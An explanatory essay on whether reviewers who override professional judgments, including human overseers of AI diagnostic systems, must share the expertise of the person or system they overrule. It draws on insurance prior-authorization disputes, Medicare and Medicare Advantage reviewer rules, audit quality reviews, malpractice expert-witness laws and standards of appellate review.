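# Should the people who oversee AI share the expertise of the judgments they override?

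## What does it mean to match a reviewer's expertise to a judgment?

In many professions, one person can overrule another's judgment. Appeal judges reverse trial judges, journal editors reject papers that their authors consider finished, and in the United States a health insurer's doctor can refuse payment for treatment that the patient's own doctor ordered. To override a judgment is to replace or cancel it after a person or system has made it. A reviewer is a person with the power to override another professional, and an overseer is a person with the power to override, stop or send back the judgment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Professions have long disagreed about how much a reviewer must know about the work under review. The strictest answer is to require a matched reviewer, someone with training and experience in the same field as the judgment. People who write rules for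 AI now face the same question, but the system they want checked may be better at the task than anyone available to check it.

The dispute is most bitter in American health insurance. *Use of Inhaled Nitric Oxide (iNO) in Preterm Infants*, a template letter that hospitals can adapt when an insurer refuses to pay, describes the case of K, a premature baby. On the second day of life, K's breathing failed and the team put K back on a ventilator. An urgent heart ultrasound confirmed persistent pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs. The team started inhaled nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes those vessels, and K improved quickly. The insurer denied the claim. K's hospital answered in writing, but doctors often have this argument by telephone. A neonatologist, a specialist in the care of sick newborns, explains the treatment to a doctor at the insurance company.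 *Insurance denials* (Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports, based on accounts from heads of American neonatology divisions, that the insurer's doctor is often not a neonatologist.

The outcome of the conversation can depend on why a premature baby is short of oxygen. The letter's writer concedes that research does not support nitric oxide for "hypoxia of prematurity", meaning low oxygen due to prematurity alone, but argues that the support is ample and growing for premature babies with pulmonary hypertension. A doctor from another field may correctly remember that the evidence in premature babies is poor, and mistakenly refuse the drug to a baby with pulmonary hypertension.

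*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system tested on actors playing patients. The system takes the patient's history by text chat and gives no individual medical advice. It then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever seems wrong, and either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This doctor reviews the case from text alone, whereas the neonatologist's opponent on the telephone could at least ask a colleague what the baby looked like.

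That doctor's job may involve more than catching mistakes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want a clinician to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. If they are right, an overseer should have more than skill at diagnosis.

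### From request to external appeal

Insurers call the whole process utilization management: deciding, on grounds of medical need, whether to pay for care. It usually runs like this.

1. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with supporting records. When the insurer demands this before treatment starts, the step is called prior authorization. With hospital care the insurer may examine the claim afterwards instead.
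2. The insurer's staff compare the request with written criteria.
3. The insurer approves the request or issues an adverse determination, a decision to refuse or reduce coverage.
4. The treating clinician argues the case with the insurer's clinician in a peer-to-peer call. Henry (2024), in *Fixing prior auth*, a news article for the American Medical Association (AMA), notes that the call can serve either to win approval or to contest a denial.
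5. The doctor, hospital or patient appeals to the insurer, usually with a letter like K's.
6. If that fails, an independent reviewer outside the company may take up the case.

The peer-to-peer call can come at different points in the process. A surgeon in ENTtoday's *How Current Peer-to-Peer Sessions Profoundly Impact Patient Care and Physician Wellbeing* (2023) describes gathering documents, waiting, and appealing the first denial before scheduling the call, and adds that some insurers deny without offering one. The call can also come after the patient has recovered. A doctor on the NEJM (2025) blog had treated a 64-year-old man for acute kidney injury and a falling blood count. Days later, the doctor received an email saying that the insurer would not pay for inpatient care and asking whether the doctor had time for a peer-to-peer call.

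The written criteria in the second step explain why the call matters so much for babies like K. According to Louisiana Healthcare Connections' *Therapeutic Utilization of Inhaled Nitric Oxide* (2023), the evidence that the gas improves oxygen levels comes particularly from trials in newborns at or near full term. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas (2025) accordingly lists it as potentially necessary for respiratory failure in babies of 34 weeks' gestation or more. Under Health Partners Plans' *Inhaled Nitric Oxide* policy, use below 34 weeks "could be limited to peer-to-peer review for exceptional circumstances". The insurer's doctor may therefore be brought in for the cases that the written criteria don't cover.

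### Four powers

"Override" covers several powers that ask for different amounts of knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways an overseer can intervene. Insurance reviewers can do much the same. For the purpose of asking what a person must know, the useful division is this:

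| Power | In an insurance review | With an AI diagnosis | The least the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Withhold approval | Keep the diagnosis from the patient | That something is wrong, or too risky |
| Send back | Ask for the missing ultrasound report | Ask for more questions to the patient | Which fact or step is missing |
| Refer | Pass the file to a neonatologist | Pass the case to a specialist | Where one's own knowledge ends, and who knows more |
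| Replace | Approve a different treatment | Rewrite the diagnosis or plan | What the right answer is |

Replacing an AI system's judgment takes the most expertise because it is usually easier to see that an answer is wrong than to find the right one. Suppose ten conditions could explain a patient's symptoms and the system has picked one. A doctor who notices that this condition cannot cause the patient's rash has good reason to stop the diagnosis, but nine possible conditions remain. To replace the diagnosis, the doctor must choose among the nine and be more likely to choose well than the system was. The difference between stopping and replacing shrinks when a question has only two answers. In a worked example from Gaube and colleagues, software checks head scans for bleeding, and a radiologist who rejects "no bleeding" has also diagnosed a bleed.

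Stopping a machine is often a more modest power than replacing its decision with another. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone hitting the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker, which takes no knowledge of robotics. Medical decisions can seldom be stopped this simply. A baby in respiratory failure who does not get nitric oxide gets some other treatment, and may do worse on it, so refusing one treatment can amount to choosing another. Henry reports that an AMA-convened group of medical societies and patient representatives goes further, arguing that a company whose decisions can keep patients from care is essentially practicing medicine. That argument is strongest when the decision comes before treatment. It is weaker in K's case, because K had already received the gas and the refusal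 settled only who would pay for it.

### What a reviewer needs besides the field

Matching a reviewer's expertise to a judgment ensures only that the reviewer knows the field. A sound override also requires knowledge of the particular case and the rules, as well as independence, time and authority. A person can easily have some of these without the rest.

A neonatologist on the insurer's staff could be an expert in pulmonary hypertension and still refuse K's treatment because nobody had sent the ultrasound result. The letter's writer politely grants that the information "may not have been available to the reviewer initially". Other reviewers have the information but lack the expertise. Henry gives the example of an obstetrician-gynecologist whom an insurer asks to rule on neurosurgery. That doctor may have the complete record but no good way to tell which parts of it matter.

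Knowing the rules is separate from having medical expertise. A specialist adds little when the only question is whether a case meets a criterion such as a 34-week limit, because anyone who can count weeks can apply it. K's neonatologist may know the baby and the science thoroughly but not know that the insurer makes exceptions.

A reviewer can be competent without being independent. An insurer's own reviewer, even with matching expertise, works for the company that would have to pay, and the treating doctor has a stake in the plan they made. Sterz and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where a personnel manager must watch an AI system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, however well the manager knows hiring.

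A reviewer who would approve a treatment may respond too late. Debra Patt, a breast oncologist in Texas, told the AMA that she waited weeks for an insurer's doctor to call back about a new drug combination. She thought the reviewer would have approved it. In the meantime she gave a more standard chemotherapy, which did not help, and the patient later died. A person overseeing an AI may also run out of time if the system allows only seconds for an override before it acts.

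As for authority, the AMA's policy is that a peer-to-peer call should end in a decision that takes effect, with at most one extra day allowed in special circumstances. The AMA would not need to ask for this if the person on the call could always decide. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for the equivalent problem in overseeing machines, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where the overseer's actions have no effect by default.

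The two groups of oversight researchers differ slightly on how central field knowledge is among these. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer by four conditions: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being awake and attentive), and the intention to reduce risk. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition, because expertise matters only in making it more likely that the overseer knows what is going on. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, include relevant skill and domain knowledge in their account of whether an overseer is able to act, alongside authority and willingness. If expertise is only a route to the necessary knowledge, other routes may exist, and anyone who insists on matching assumes that they are worse.

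### Credentials, skill, and talking versus doing

Rules about reviewers mostly rely on credentials such as a license, a specialty certificate, or years in practice. Officials can check these quickly, but credentials show only that a person once met a standard, not how well that person reviews.

Describing a reviewer's skill requires two numbers: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong judgments the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate, which is the share of correct judgments the reviewer overrides. Neither means much alone, since a doctor who overrides every judgment has a perfect catch rate. Two neonatologists with the same certificate may differ on both rates.

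People can also be experts without having credentials. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) discusses Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep graze and how rainwater moves across the fells. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Within science, too, the few people at the center of a specialist debate have no more diplomas than their colleagues outside it, but they have more experience of the work and of each other.

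Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough to do the work of a field and add to it, while interactional expertise is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. People with contributory expertise normally have interactional expertise too, but some people have only the interactional kind. Collins, the best-known example, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing physics himself. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project. Barish maintained that a 40-meter prototype had already got its noise low enough, so the 4-kilometer detectors needed only their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement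 of the light that the big detectors would use. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise of its own, though he called such noise technical and not fundamental.

This is a good question for a reviewer to ask, and it came from someone who could not have built either machine. In the terms of the table, Collins knew enough to send the claim back but not enough to replace it. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and by his own account the attempt was futile.

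The distinction implies that a reviewer may be able to judge work without being able to do it. Collins and Evans argue that peer review of scientific papers and grant applications would be impossible without interactional expertise. On their view, a person can learn enough about a practice through talk alone to match practitioners in technical judgment. A pediatrician who has worked alongside neonatologists for years might therefore understand K's case perfectly well and still fail a requirement that reviewers share the specialty. Collins and Evans also describe an intermediate case, "referred expertise", in which the manager of a large scientific project has done contributory work in a related field and knows from experience what such work involves. They trust this expertise only when the fields are close, and warn that scientists who pronounce on distant fields nearly always rely on myths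 about how science works.

Interactional expertise is still hard to acquire. Collins did pass a test in which judges tried to tell his written answers from a physicist's, but only after nearly a decade of immersion, with mathematical questions banned and the answers edited to remove signs of style. He also observes that a clear explanation makes people feel they understand when they do not, which ought to worry anyone who decides a case after a short telephone call or a fluent machine-written summary. The reviewer of their book in American Scientist describes the skill as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk", and accepts that this is sometimes adequate. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins applies the category too broadly, treating activists, journalists, critics and some administrators as if they all knew the same sort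 of thing. The objection has some force for review, because "can discuss the field" is a vague qualification until someone tests it.

### When the expert stops looking

Even an expert overseer can fail if they don't use their expertise. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older wording, in which people take the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist with this bias may miss a bleed on a scan because they didn't look for it, even though they had the skill to find it.

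The bias develops from sensible behavior. When a system gives right answers for weeks, the overseer reasonably turns to other tasks. Nothing bad happens, and the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Better systems therefore make the bias worse. The insurer's doctor is under a different pressure, since a refusal saves the employer money.

Overseers who do check an output can still be biased by it. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant starts to notice the facts that fit it. One possible remedy is to show overseers the machine's answer only after they have formed an opinion, though that assumes they can form one unaided. Reporting requirements can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they lack a good explanation for rejecting it.

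## How do professions decide who may review whose judgment?

A profession can guard against bad overrides by matching reviewers to the work or by limiting the grounds on which they may overturn a decision. One hypothesis is that each profession does one or the other. If so, a rule-writer who cannot find matched reviewers could compensate by letting the available ones correct only obvious mistakes. The rules for Medicare reviewers, auditors, malpractice witnesses, journal referees and appeal judges are a fair test of this hypothesis because they developed separately and vary considerably in how close a match they require.

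### A doctor, then a specialist, then a lawyer

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. It pays contractors called quality improvement organizations (QIOs) to check whether care was necessary, good enough and given in the right setting. *Quality Improvement Organization Review*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines peer review as review by practitioners "in the same professional field".

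The eCFR's *Reviewer qualifications and participation* requires a licensed physician to make the first decision to deny care that a physician ordered, and a dentist to do the same for a dentist's care. The physicians need not share a specialty, so a psychiatrist can refuse payment for a neurosurgeon's operation. The rule is stricter about geography, since the reviewer must come from the area that the Quality Improvement Organization covers, and stricter still about conflicts of interest. Nobody may review a case if they or a close relative helped plan or carry out the treatment, belong to the patient's family, or own 5 percent or more of the hospital.

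When no dentist is available to review a dentist's care, a physician may deny it with the same authority a dentist would have. For care by other practitioners, such as physical therapists, the eCFR's *Involvement of health care practitioners other than physicians* still leaves the denial to a physician or dentist, but requires a physician to first consult someone from the practitioner's own profession. The QIO can skip the consultation if it has been unable to obtain a list of such people.

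Before any denial, the QIO must let the treating doctor discuss the case, which is Medicare's equivalent of the peer-to-peer call. A patient, doctor or hospital that still disagrees has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration, where the rules for matching the reviewer's expertise to the case are stricter. The eCFR's *Utilization and Quality Control Quality Improvement Organization (QIO) Reconsiderations and Appeals* calls for a new reviewer who specializes in the type of service, except where this "would compromise the effectiveness or efficiency of QIO review".

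The exception is broad, since finding a specialist nearly always takes longer than using whoever is on hand. It is easiest to defend when the patient is still in the hospital, because the QIO has only three working days to decide, compared with 30 in most other cases. The treating doctor may also struggle to learn who made the original denial, because the QIO cannot name the physicians who assisted in it without their consent.

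If at least $200 is still in dispute, the patient, but not the doctor or hospital, can take the case to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes over government decisions. The hearing rule, as FindLaw prints it, requires the judge or a government attorney to review the case "de novo", meaning from the beginning, with no deference to earlier decisions. The judge can hear witnesses and take new evidence, but the rules don't require medical training. The required medical expertise therefore rises at the second stage and disappears at the third, while reviewers' freedom to override never narrows. The risk is limited because only patients can ask for the hearing, so a judge who wrongly overrides a denial mostly costs Medicare money.

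### The auditor who may not fix the audit

Accounting has the strictest matching rule of the group. When a firm audits a company, one partner leads the team, and a second senior auditor must approve the work before the firm can release its report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1220* requires the second auditor to have the knowledge and competence needed to lead the audit under review. An amended version, due to take effect on December 15, 2026, keeps that requirement.

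This is a closer match than a shared license or certificate because it refers to a particular job. Someone who could lead the audit of a retail chain might not be fit to lead the audit of a bank. The PCAOB's staff paper *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) therefore encourages firms to consider a reviewer's experience in the client's industry.

Despite this expertise, the reviewer has limited powers. They question the team, read its documents and assess its most important judgments. If they know of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence or a wrong overall conclusion, they must withhold approval, and the firm cannot release the report. They can send the work back, but they may not make the team's decisions for it. The partner who led the audit remains responsible for its conclusion.

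The standard's reason is objectivity, because a reviewer who corrects an audit has begun to review their own work. In a 2022 case, the PCAOB found that a reviewer had done this by carrying out audit procedures and preparing some of the working papers. For the same reason, the partner who led either of the previous two audits of a company may not review the next one, although certain small firms are exempt. This restriction excludes the person who probably knows the client best, so the PCAOB gives up some knowledge of the case to get more independence.

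A firm with no qualified reviewer can bring in one from outside. The standard has no provision for using a less competent person instead, so a firm that finds nobody cannot issue the report.

A strict match has not made the reviews reliable. PCAOB inspectors criticized the reviews at 37 percent of the firms they inspected in 2020 and 42 percent in 2022. In 82 percent of the written criticisms from 2021 and 2022, reviewers had missed problems that inspectors later found in the audits. Only 6 percent concerned a firm's failure to ensure that its reviewers were competent, independent and objective. The inspectors don't choose audits at random, and a reviewer who misses a serious problem may be less competent than their record suggests. Still, inspectors had not faulted the qualifications of most reviewers who missed problems. Lack of time is one possible explanation. In a 2023 case, the PCAOB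 found that a firm had no adequate way to keep partners' workloads low enough for them to review properly.

The reviews may still do some good. The PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, which summarizes a staff study of the standard's effects, reports some evidence that after the standard took effect, audits improved and reviewers became involved earlier. The staff add that their study cannot show that the standard caused the improvement.

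### How finely should a rule divide a profession?

An expert witness in a malpractice trial tells the jury what a competent doctor would have done. The jurors, who usually have no medical training, then decide whether the defendant fell short. The witness overrides nobody, yet some state laws require a closer match in expertise between witness and defendant than Medicare requires between its first reviewers and treating doctors.

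Michigan is one of the strict states. Section 2169 of the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (1961) requires a witness against a specialist to practice the same specialty. If the defendant is board-certified, the witness must be too. The witness must also have spent most of their working time in the previous year practicing or teaching in that specialty. A state senate committee complained in 1985 that many courts accepted anyone with a medical license, which had produced traveling "hired guns" who testified for a living and rarely treated patients.

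Michigan's legislature did not define "specialty", and the state's judges have argued about its meaning since. Neonatology, for example, is a branch of pediatrics, so it was unclear whether a general pediatrician matched a neonatologist. In *Woodard v Custer* (2006), the Michigan Supreme Court decided that subspecialties had to match as well. It barred a pediatrician from testifying about an infant's treatment in intensive care because he was not certified in pediatric critical care. In a companion case, it barred a doctor certified in internal medicine from testifying about internal medicine because he spent most of his time on infectious diseases.

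The court changed its position in 2024, in a case about a young woman who had a tube implanted to drain fluid from around her brain. Within ten days she was back in the emergency room with headaches and vomiting. A radiologist read her brain scan, emergency doctors tried and failed to relieve the pressure, and she later died of brain swelling. Her estate's witness was a neuroradiologist, a radiologist who specializes in images of the brain, spine, head and neck. The trial judge ruled that the relevant field was general diagnostic radiology and excluded him, although he was also a diagnostic radiologist.

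In *Stokes v Swofford*, the justices ruled that only the general specialty has to match. Justice Welch (2024) wrote for the majority that the trial court had in essence treated the witness as overqualified. The American Medical Association had filed a brief in support of matching subspecialties.

The looser rule has an obvious weakness in that it treats a lung specialist as a match for a heart specialist, because both practice internal medicine, a field with more than 20 subspecialties. Welch answers that trial judges can still exclude a witness whose training is irrelevant to the case, and says they would easily do so here. This is probably right for hearts and lungs, but in harder cases a judge with no medical training must decide how much medicine a doctor needs to know. A general pediatrician could now pass the first test for testifying against K's neonatologist, and the judge would have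 to work out whether that pediatrician understood pulmonary hypertension in premature babies. The Michigan Courts' *Medical Malpractice*, a guide for judges, gives the new ruling as the law and also quotes an older ruling that a witness need not be "exactly as knowledgeable" as the defendant.

The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Requirements for person giving expert testimony, executing affidavit* (2023) extends the matching requirement to subspecialties when the treatment involved one, but it includes a waiver that Michigan's section lacks. If a party has searched in good faith and found no matching expert, a judge may accept a doctor from a related field who has enough training, experience and knowledge from active practice or full-time teaching.

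Judges have applied both conditions of the waiver, which excuses a missing credential but not missing experience. American Medical News (2010) reports that the state's highest court let a woman's lawsuit proceed with a statement from a doctor in another specialty, after several doctors with the defendant's certification had failed to provide one. But an appeals panel later upheld the refusal of a waiver to someone who had also searched in good faith, because the proposed expert was not active in the relevant area of medicine (New Jersey Courts, 2017).

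### Journals match by judgment

No statute governs how scientific journals match reviewers to papers. An editor usually invites two or three researchers who have worked on the same question or used the same methods, and tries to avoid the authors' friends and recent collaborators. The reviewers can object to anything in the paper, but they only make recommendations. The editor makes the decision, and often knows less about the topic than they do.

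Editors can also divide the expertise among reviewers, asking a biologist about the biology and a statistician about the analysis. Michigan's courts don't allow this in malpractice cases, where each witness must meet every requirement alone. When the best reviewers decline, an editor asks people in neighboring fields or decides without them. In a very small field, the only close matches may be the authors' collaborators and rivals, so the editor has to choose between expertise and independence, much as the PCAOB does.

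### Judges who review what they don't practice

Appeal judges are the main counterexample to any general rule that reviewers must share the expertise of the people they review. The same three judges may hear a dispute about surgery in the morning and one about a shipping contract in the afternoon. American law limits them through standards of review, three of which matter most. Each standard sets the test a judge must apply before overriding a decision.

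- **Fresh review.** The judges decide the question as if nobody had decided it before. They use this for questions of law, such as what a word in a statute means.
- **Clear error.** The judges overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if they are firmly convinced that it is mistaken. Thinking that they would have found differently is not enough.
- **Abuse of discretion.** Some decisions, such as whether to extend a deadline, have several acceptable answers. The judges step in only if the trial judge chose something outside that range.

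The Michigan radiology case shows that one dispute can involve two standards of review. The justices decided afresh whether "specialty" includes subspecialties, because that is a question of law. The trial judge normally decides whether a particular witness is qualified, and the justices review that decision only for abuse of discretion.

This pattern seems to support the hypothesis. Appeal judges are experts in law and can freely overrule the trial judge on legal questions. They need a stronger reason to intervene on facts, where they have no special advantage. But the main reason for their restraint is that the trial judge saw the trial firsthand and watched the witnesses testify. The appeal judges' lack of subject expertise matters less, since the trial judge is normally a generalist too.

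Patent cases help separate these explanations. A single appeals court, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals from all over the country, so its judges generally know far more patent law than the trial judges they review. In 2015, in a dispute between the drug makers Teva and Sandoz, the Supreme Court ruled that when a trial judge finds facts while interpreting a patent, the Federal Circuit may correct only clear errors in those findings. The more specialized court therefore had to defer to the less specialized one on those facts.

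### What *Loper Bright* changed

For decades federal judges also deferred to government agencies on some questions of law under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

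The case that ended this deference concerned herring fishing. The National Marine Fisheries Service required some fishing boats to carry observers and to hire their own when the government did not pay for them. The agency estimated that this could cost up to $710 a day and cut a boat owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The fishing statute required certain other fleets to pay for observers but had no such provision for the Atlantic herring fleet. Lower courts deferred to the agency, and several family-owned fishing companies appealed.

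In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must now use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate. It reasoned that a court told to "decide" questions of law must do so independently, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024).

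Judges can still give weight to what an agency thinks. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion cites an 1878 decision that respected officials' readings of the law because the officials were usually "able men, and masters of the subject". It also describes how judges in the 1930s often treated an agency's findings of fact as binding if there was evidence to support them. Judges still review such findings with deference.

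*Loper Bright* gave generalist judges wider grounds for overriding specialists without giving them any more knowledge of fisheries. If reviewers should share the expertise of the judgments they override, this looks like a mistake. The majority's answer is that interpreting a statute is legal work, so judges have the right expertise. Expertise matters on both views, but they differ on which kind a judgment requires. Some judgments require two kinds. The fishing statute allows measures that are "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery", and a judge who knows only law will find it hard to tell which measures qualify.

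### Do narrower grounds replace expertise?

The table compares the rules on the same points.

| Review | Who may review | Required match | What the reviewer may do | If there is no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, first denial | Physician or dentist | Same type of license | Deny payment after offering a discussion | A physician decides |
| Medicare, reconsideration | A different physician or dentist | Specialist in the type of service | Decide again, with new evidence | A non-specialist decides, if efficiency requires it |
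| Medicare, hearing | Administrative law judge or government attorney | None in medicine | Decide afresh | Does not arise |
| Audit | Senior auditor, inside or outside the firm | Competent to lead that audit | Withhold approval | No report |
| Malpractice witness, Michigan | Doctor who practices or teaches | Same general specialty | Advise the jury | No waiver |
| Malpractice witness, New Jersey | Doctor who practices or teaches | Same specialty or subspecialty | Advise the jury | A judge may accept a related field |
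| Journal | Researchers whom the editor invites | Close to the topic or method | Advise the editor | The editor looks further afield or decides alone |
| Appeal court | Judges | Law, whatever the subject | Decide law afresh, correct facts only for clear error | Does not arise |

Under the hypothesis, each review should have either a reviewer whose expertise closely matches the judgment under review or narrow grounds for overriding it. Audit has both, but the Medicare hearing has neither. Medicare's first denial doesn't fit either, because the reviewer's expertise is only a loose match and the reviewer has no duty to defer to the treating doctor. Juries are another exception, since jurors need no medical knowledge and owe the defendant's judgment no special deference. They rely on a witness whose expertise matches the defendant's, much as a Medicare physician consults a physical therapist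 before denying a physical therapist's care.

The last column gives more direct evidence that rule-writers don't regard narrow grounds as a substitute for expertise. If they did, they would reduce a reviewer's power whenever they stopped requiring matching expertise, and none of these rules does that. The physician who stands in for a dentist can deny as freely as the dentist could. A non-specialist who reconsiders a Medicare case does not have to find a clear error before upholding the denial. Once New Jersey's judges find someone with related experience, the waiver sets no special limit on that person's testimony.

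The professions that limit the grounds on which a reviewer may challenge a judgment mostly do so for reasons that would apply however expert the reviewer was. In auditing, the PCAOB wants to keep the reviewer objective and the lead partner responsible. Appeal judges defer on facts because they did not hear the witnesses.

Narrower grounds for overriding a judgment could still compensate for weak expertise, even if no profession adopted them for that purpose. In an invented example, 10 of 100 judgments are wrong, and a reviewer who knows the field poorly decides every case afresh. The reviewer fixes 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly overturns 18 of the 90 correct judgments, so the number of wrong judgments rises from 10 to 22. If the same reviewer may correct only clear errors, and so fixes 3 and wrongly overturns 1 correct judgment, 8 wrong judgments remain, which is better than no review. The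 reviewer now catches 30 percent of errors instead of 60, but wrongly overturns only about 1 percent of correct judgments instead of 20.

The second result depends on reviewers being right when they feel sure. People who know a little about a field are often confident about the wrong things, and a clear-error rule doesn't restrain them. A doctor from another field could be firmly convinced that K's treatment was a mistake.

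## Who may overrule a doctor on an insurer's behalf?

Who may overrule a doctor depends on who pays for the care. State legislatures regulate the insurance policies sold in their states. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people on Medicare can choose instead of the traditional program. A different federal law covers employer plans. A hospital treating two babies with K's condition could therefore have to argue with a neonatologist about one and with a licensed physician from any specialty about the other.

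### From any license to the same specialty

The loosest laws require only a license. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of state insurance regulators, charted the state laws in July 2025. Its entry for Arkansas lists a licensed physician, with no mention of specialty.

An appropriate-expertise rule requires the reviewer to have relevant training or experience, but not a particular specialty. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, adopted this kind of rule in 2023 for first denials in Medicare Advantage. A same-specialty rule requires the reviewer to belong to the treating doctor's specialty, or to one that usually manages the patient's condition. Under the D.C. Code's *Review personnel qualifications*, the District of Columbia also accepts a reviewer from a similar specialty. Michigan does so only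 if the insurer cannot find an exact match in time.

The table gives each rule's operative words and applies the rule to K's case as if it governed K's insurer. The wording for Michigan comes from the NAIC's summary of the statute.

| Rule | Operative words | Could a general pediatrician refuse K's nitric oxide? |
|---|---|---|
| License only (Arkansas) | "a current and unrestricted Arkansas license to practice medicine" | Yes, and so could a psychiatrist |
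| Appropriate expertise (Medicare Advantage) | "expertise in the field of medicine or health care that is appropriate" to the request | Yes, with relevant training or experience in newborn intensive care |
| Same or similar specialty (District of Columbia) | "same or similar specialty as a physician who typically manages" the condition | Only if pediatrics counts as similar to neonatology |
| Same specialty (Michigan) | "board certified or eligible in the same specialty" as those who usually treat the condition | Only if "specialty" means pediatrics as a whole, or the insurer finds no neonatologist in time |

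Michigan's rule is the strictest in the table, but it may be looser than it looks because a court in the state ruled in 2024 that malpractice witnesses need not match a defendant's subspecialty. If judges read the insurance statute the same way, a general pediatrician would count as a match for a neonatologist.

Same-specialty rules also differ in which doctors the reviewer must match. The District and Michigan use the doctors who typically manage the condition, while Tennessee and Kentucky, according to the NAIC, use the doctor who made the request. For K, both rules lead to a neonatologist, but they give different results when a generalist orders something specialized. If a family doctor requests a brain scan for a patient with seizures, another family doctor would be a match in Tennessee, while the District's wording points to a neurologist. Tennessee's rule gives the treating doctor a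 peer to argue with, but the District's is better suited to getting the decision right because it starts from the medical problem.

### Why Medicare declined to require the same specialty

Before 2023, a Medicare Advantage plan that expected to refuse care as medically unnecessary had to have the request reviewed by a clinician with "sufficient medical and other expertise", but the regulation didn't say in what field. CMS now requires expertise in a field appropriate to the service, along with knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. Plans already had to meet this standard on appeal, where Congress had called for "a physician with appropriate expertise in the field of medicine which necessitates treatment". CMS extended it to the first decision, but allowed a nurse, therapist or other suitable professional to make that decision instead of a physician. CMS expected better first reviews to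 lead to fewer denials and appeals.

The requirement applies only when a plan expects to deny some or all of a request for lack of medical necessity. A plan can approve a doctor's request without consulting an expert. The rule therefore guards against false overrides, in which a plan refuses care the patient needs, but not against the approval of unnecessary care.

Most people who commented on the proposal supported it, but they disagreed about how closely a reviewer's expertise should match the case. CMS had suggested that if a plan intended to refuse a home nebulizer, a machine that turns liquid medicine into a mist, someone with respiratory expertise, such as a respiratory therapist, should review the decision. One commenter wanted CMS to also allow specialists in internal medicine, who also know why a patient with severe asthma or chronic lung disease might need one. CMS neither approved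 nor excluded internists as a group, but it told another commenter that a generalist would need "relevant training or experience" in the field concerned. An internist who regularly treats lung disease could presumably refuse the nebulizer, but not one who has practiced only kidney medicine for twenty years.

This example favors the looser rule because the person who knows a requested service best is sometimes not a physician. Respiratory therapists work with nebulizers every day, but any rule that required the treating doctor's specialty would exclude them.

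The second example, admission to an inpatient rehabilitation facility, is more difficult. These facilities provide intensive therapy under medical supervision, for instance after a stroke. Several commenters pointed out that traditional Medicare requires a physician trained in inpatient rehabilitation for an admission, and argued that a plan should need the same expertise to refuse one. CMS replied that the reviewer must be able to tell whether the patient needs intensive rehabilitation, continued medical supervision and coordinated care. It concluded that a rehabilitation physician, a neurosurgeon, a physical therapist or a rehabilitation nurse could each do this.

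CMS sensibly started from the questions that a reviewer must answer, but its list of reviewers is generous. It seems to have listed people who could each answer some of the questions well and assumed that they could answer them all. A physical therapist can judge how much therapy a patient is likely to tolerate, but may not be equipped to judge whether the patient's heart condition calls for continued supervision by a doctor. A neurosurgeon may be able to answer the medical question but not the one about therapy.

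### Credentials against flexibility

The case for a same-specialty rule rests partly on enforcement. One commenter noted that anyone can verify a specialty from a physician's credentialing documents, whereas "expertise in the field" is not readily verifiable. Numerous others found the word "expertise" too vague, and one predicted that nothing would change unless CMS specified a level of training. Commenters proposed several firmer tests:

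- a minimum number of years of specialized training
- a minimum number of relevant procedures that the reviewer has performed successfully
- board certification in oncology or hematology for decisions about cancer or blood disorders
- expertise "equal or greater" than the treating physician's

A regulator could check the first three from records. The last would be harder to apply than the wording it was meant to replace, because someone would have to rank two doctors.

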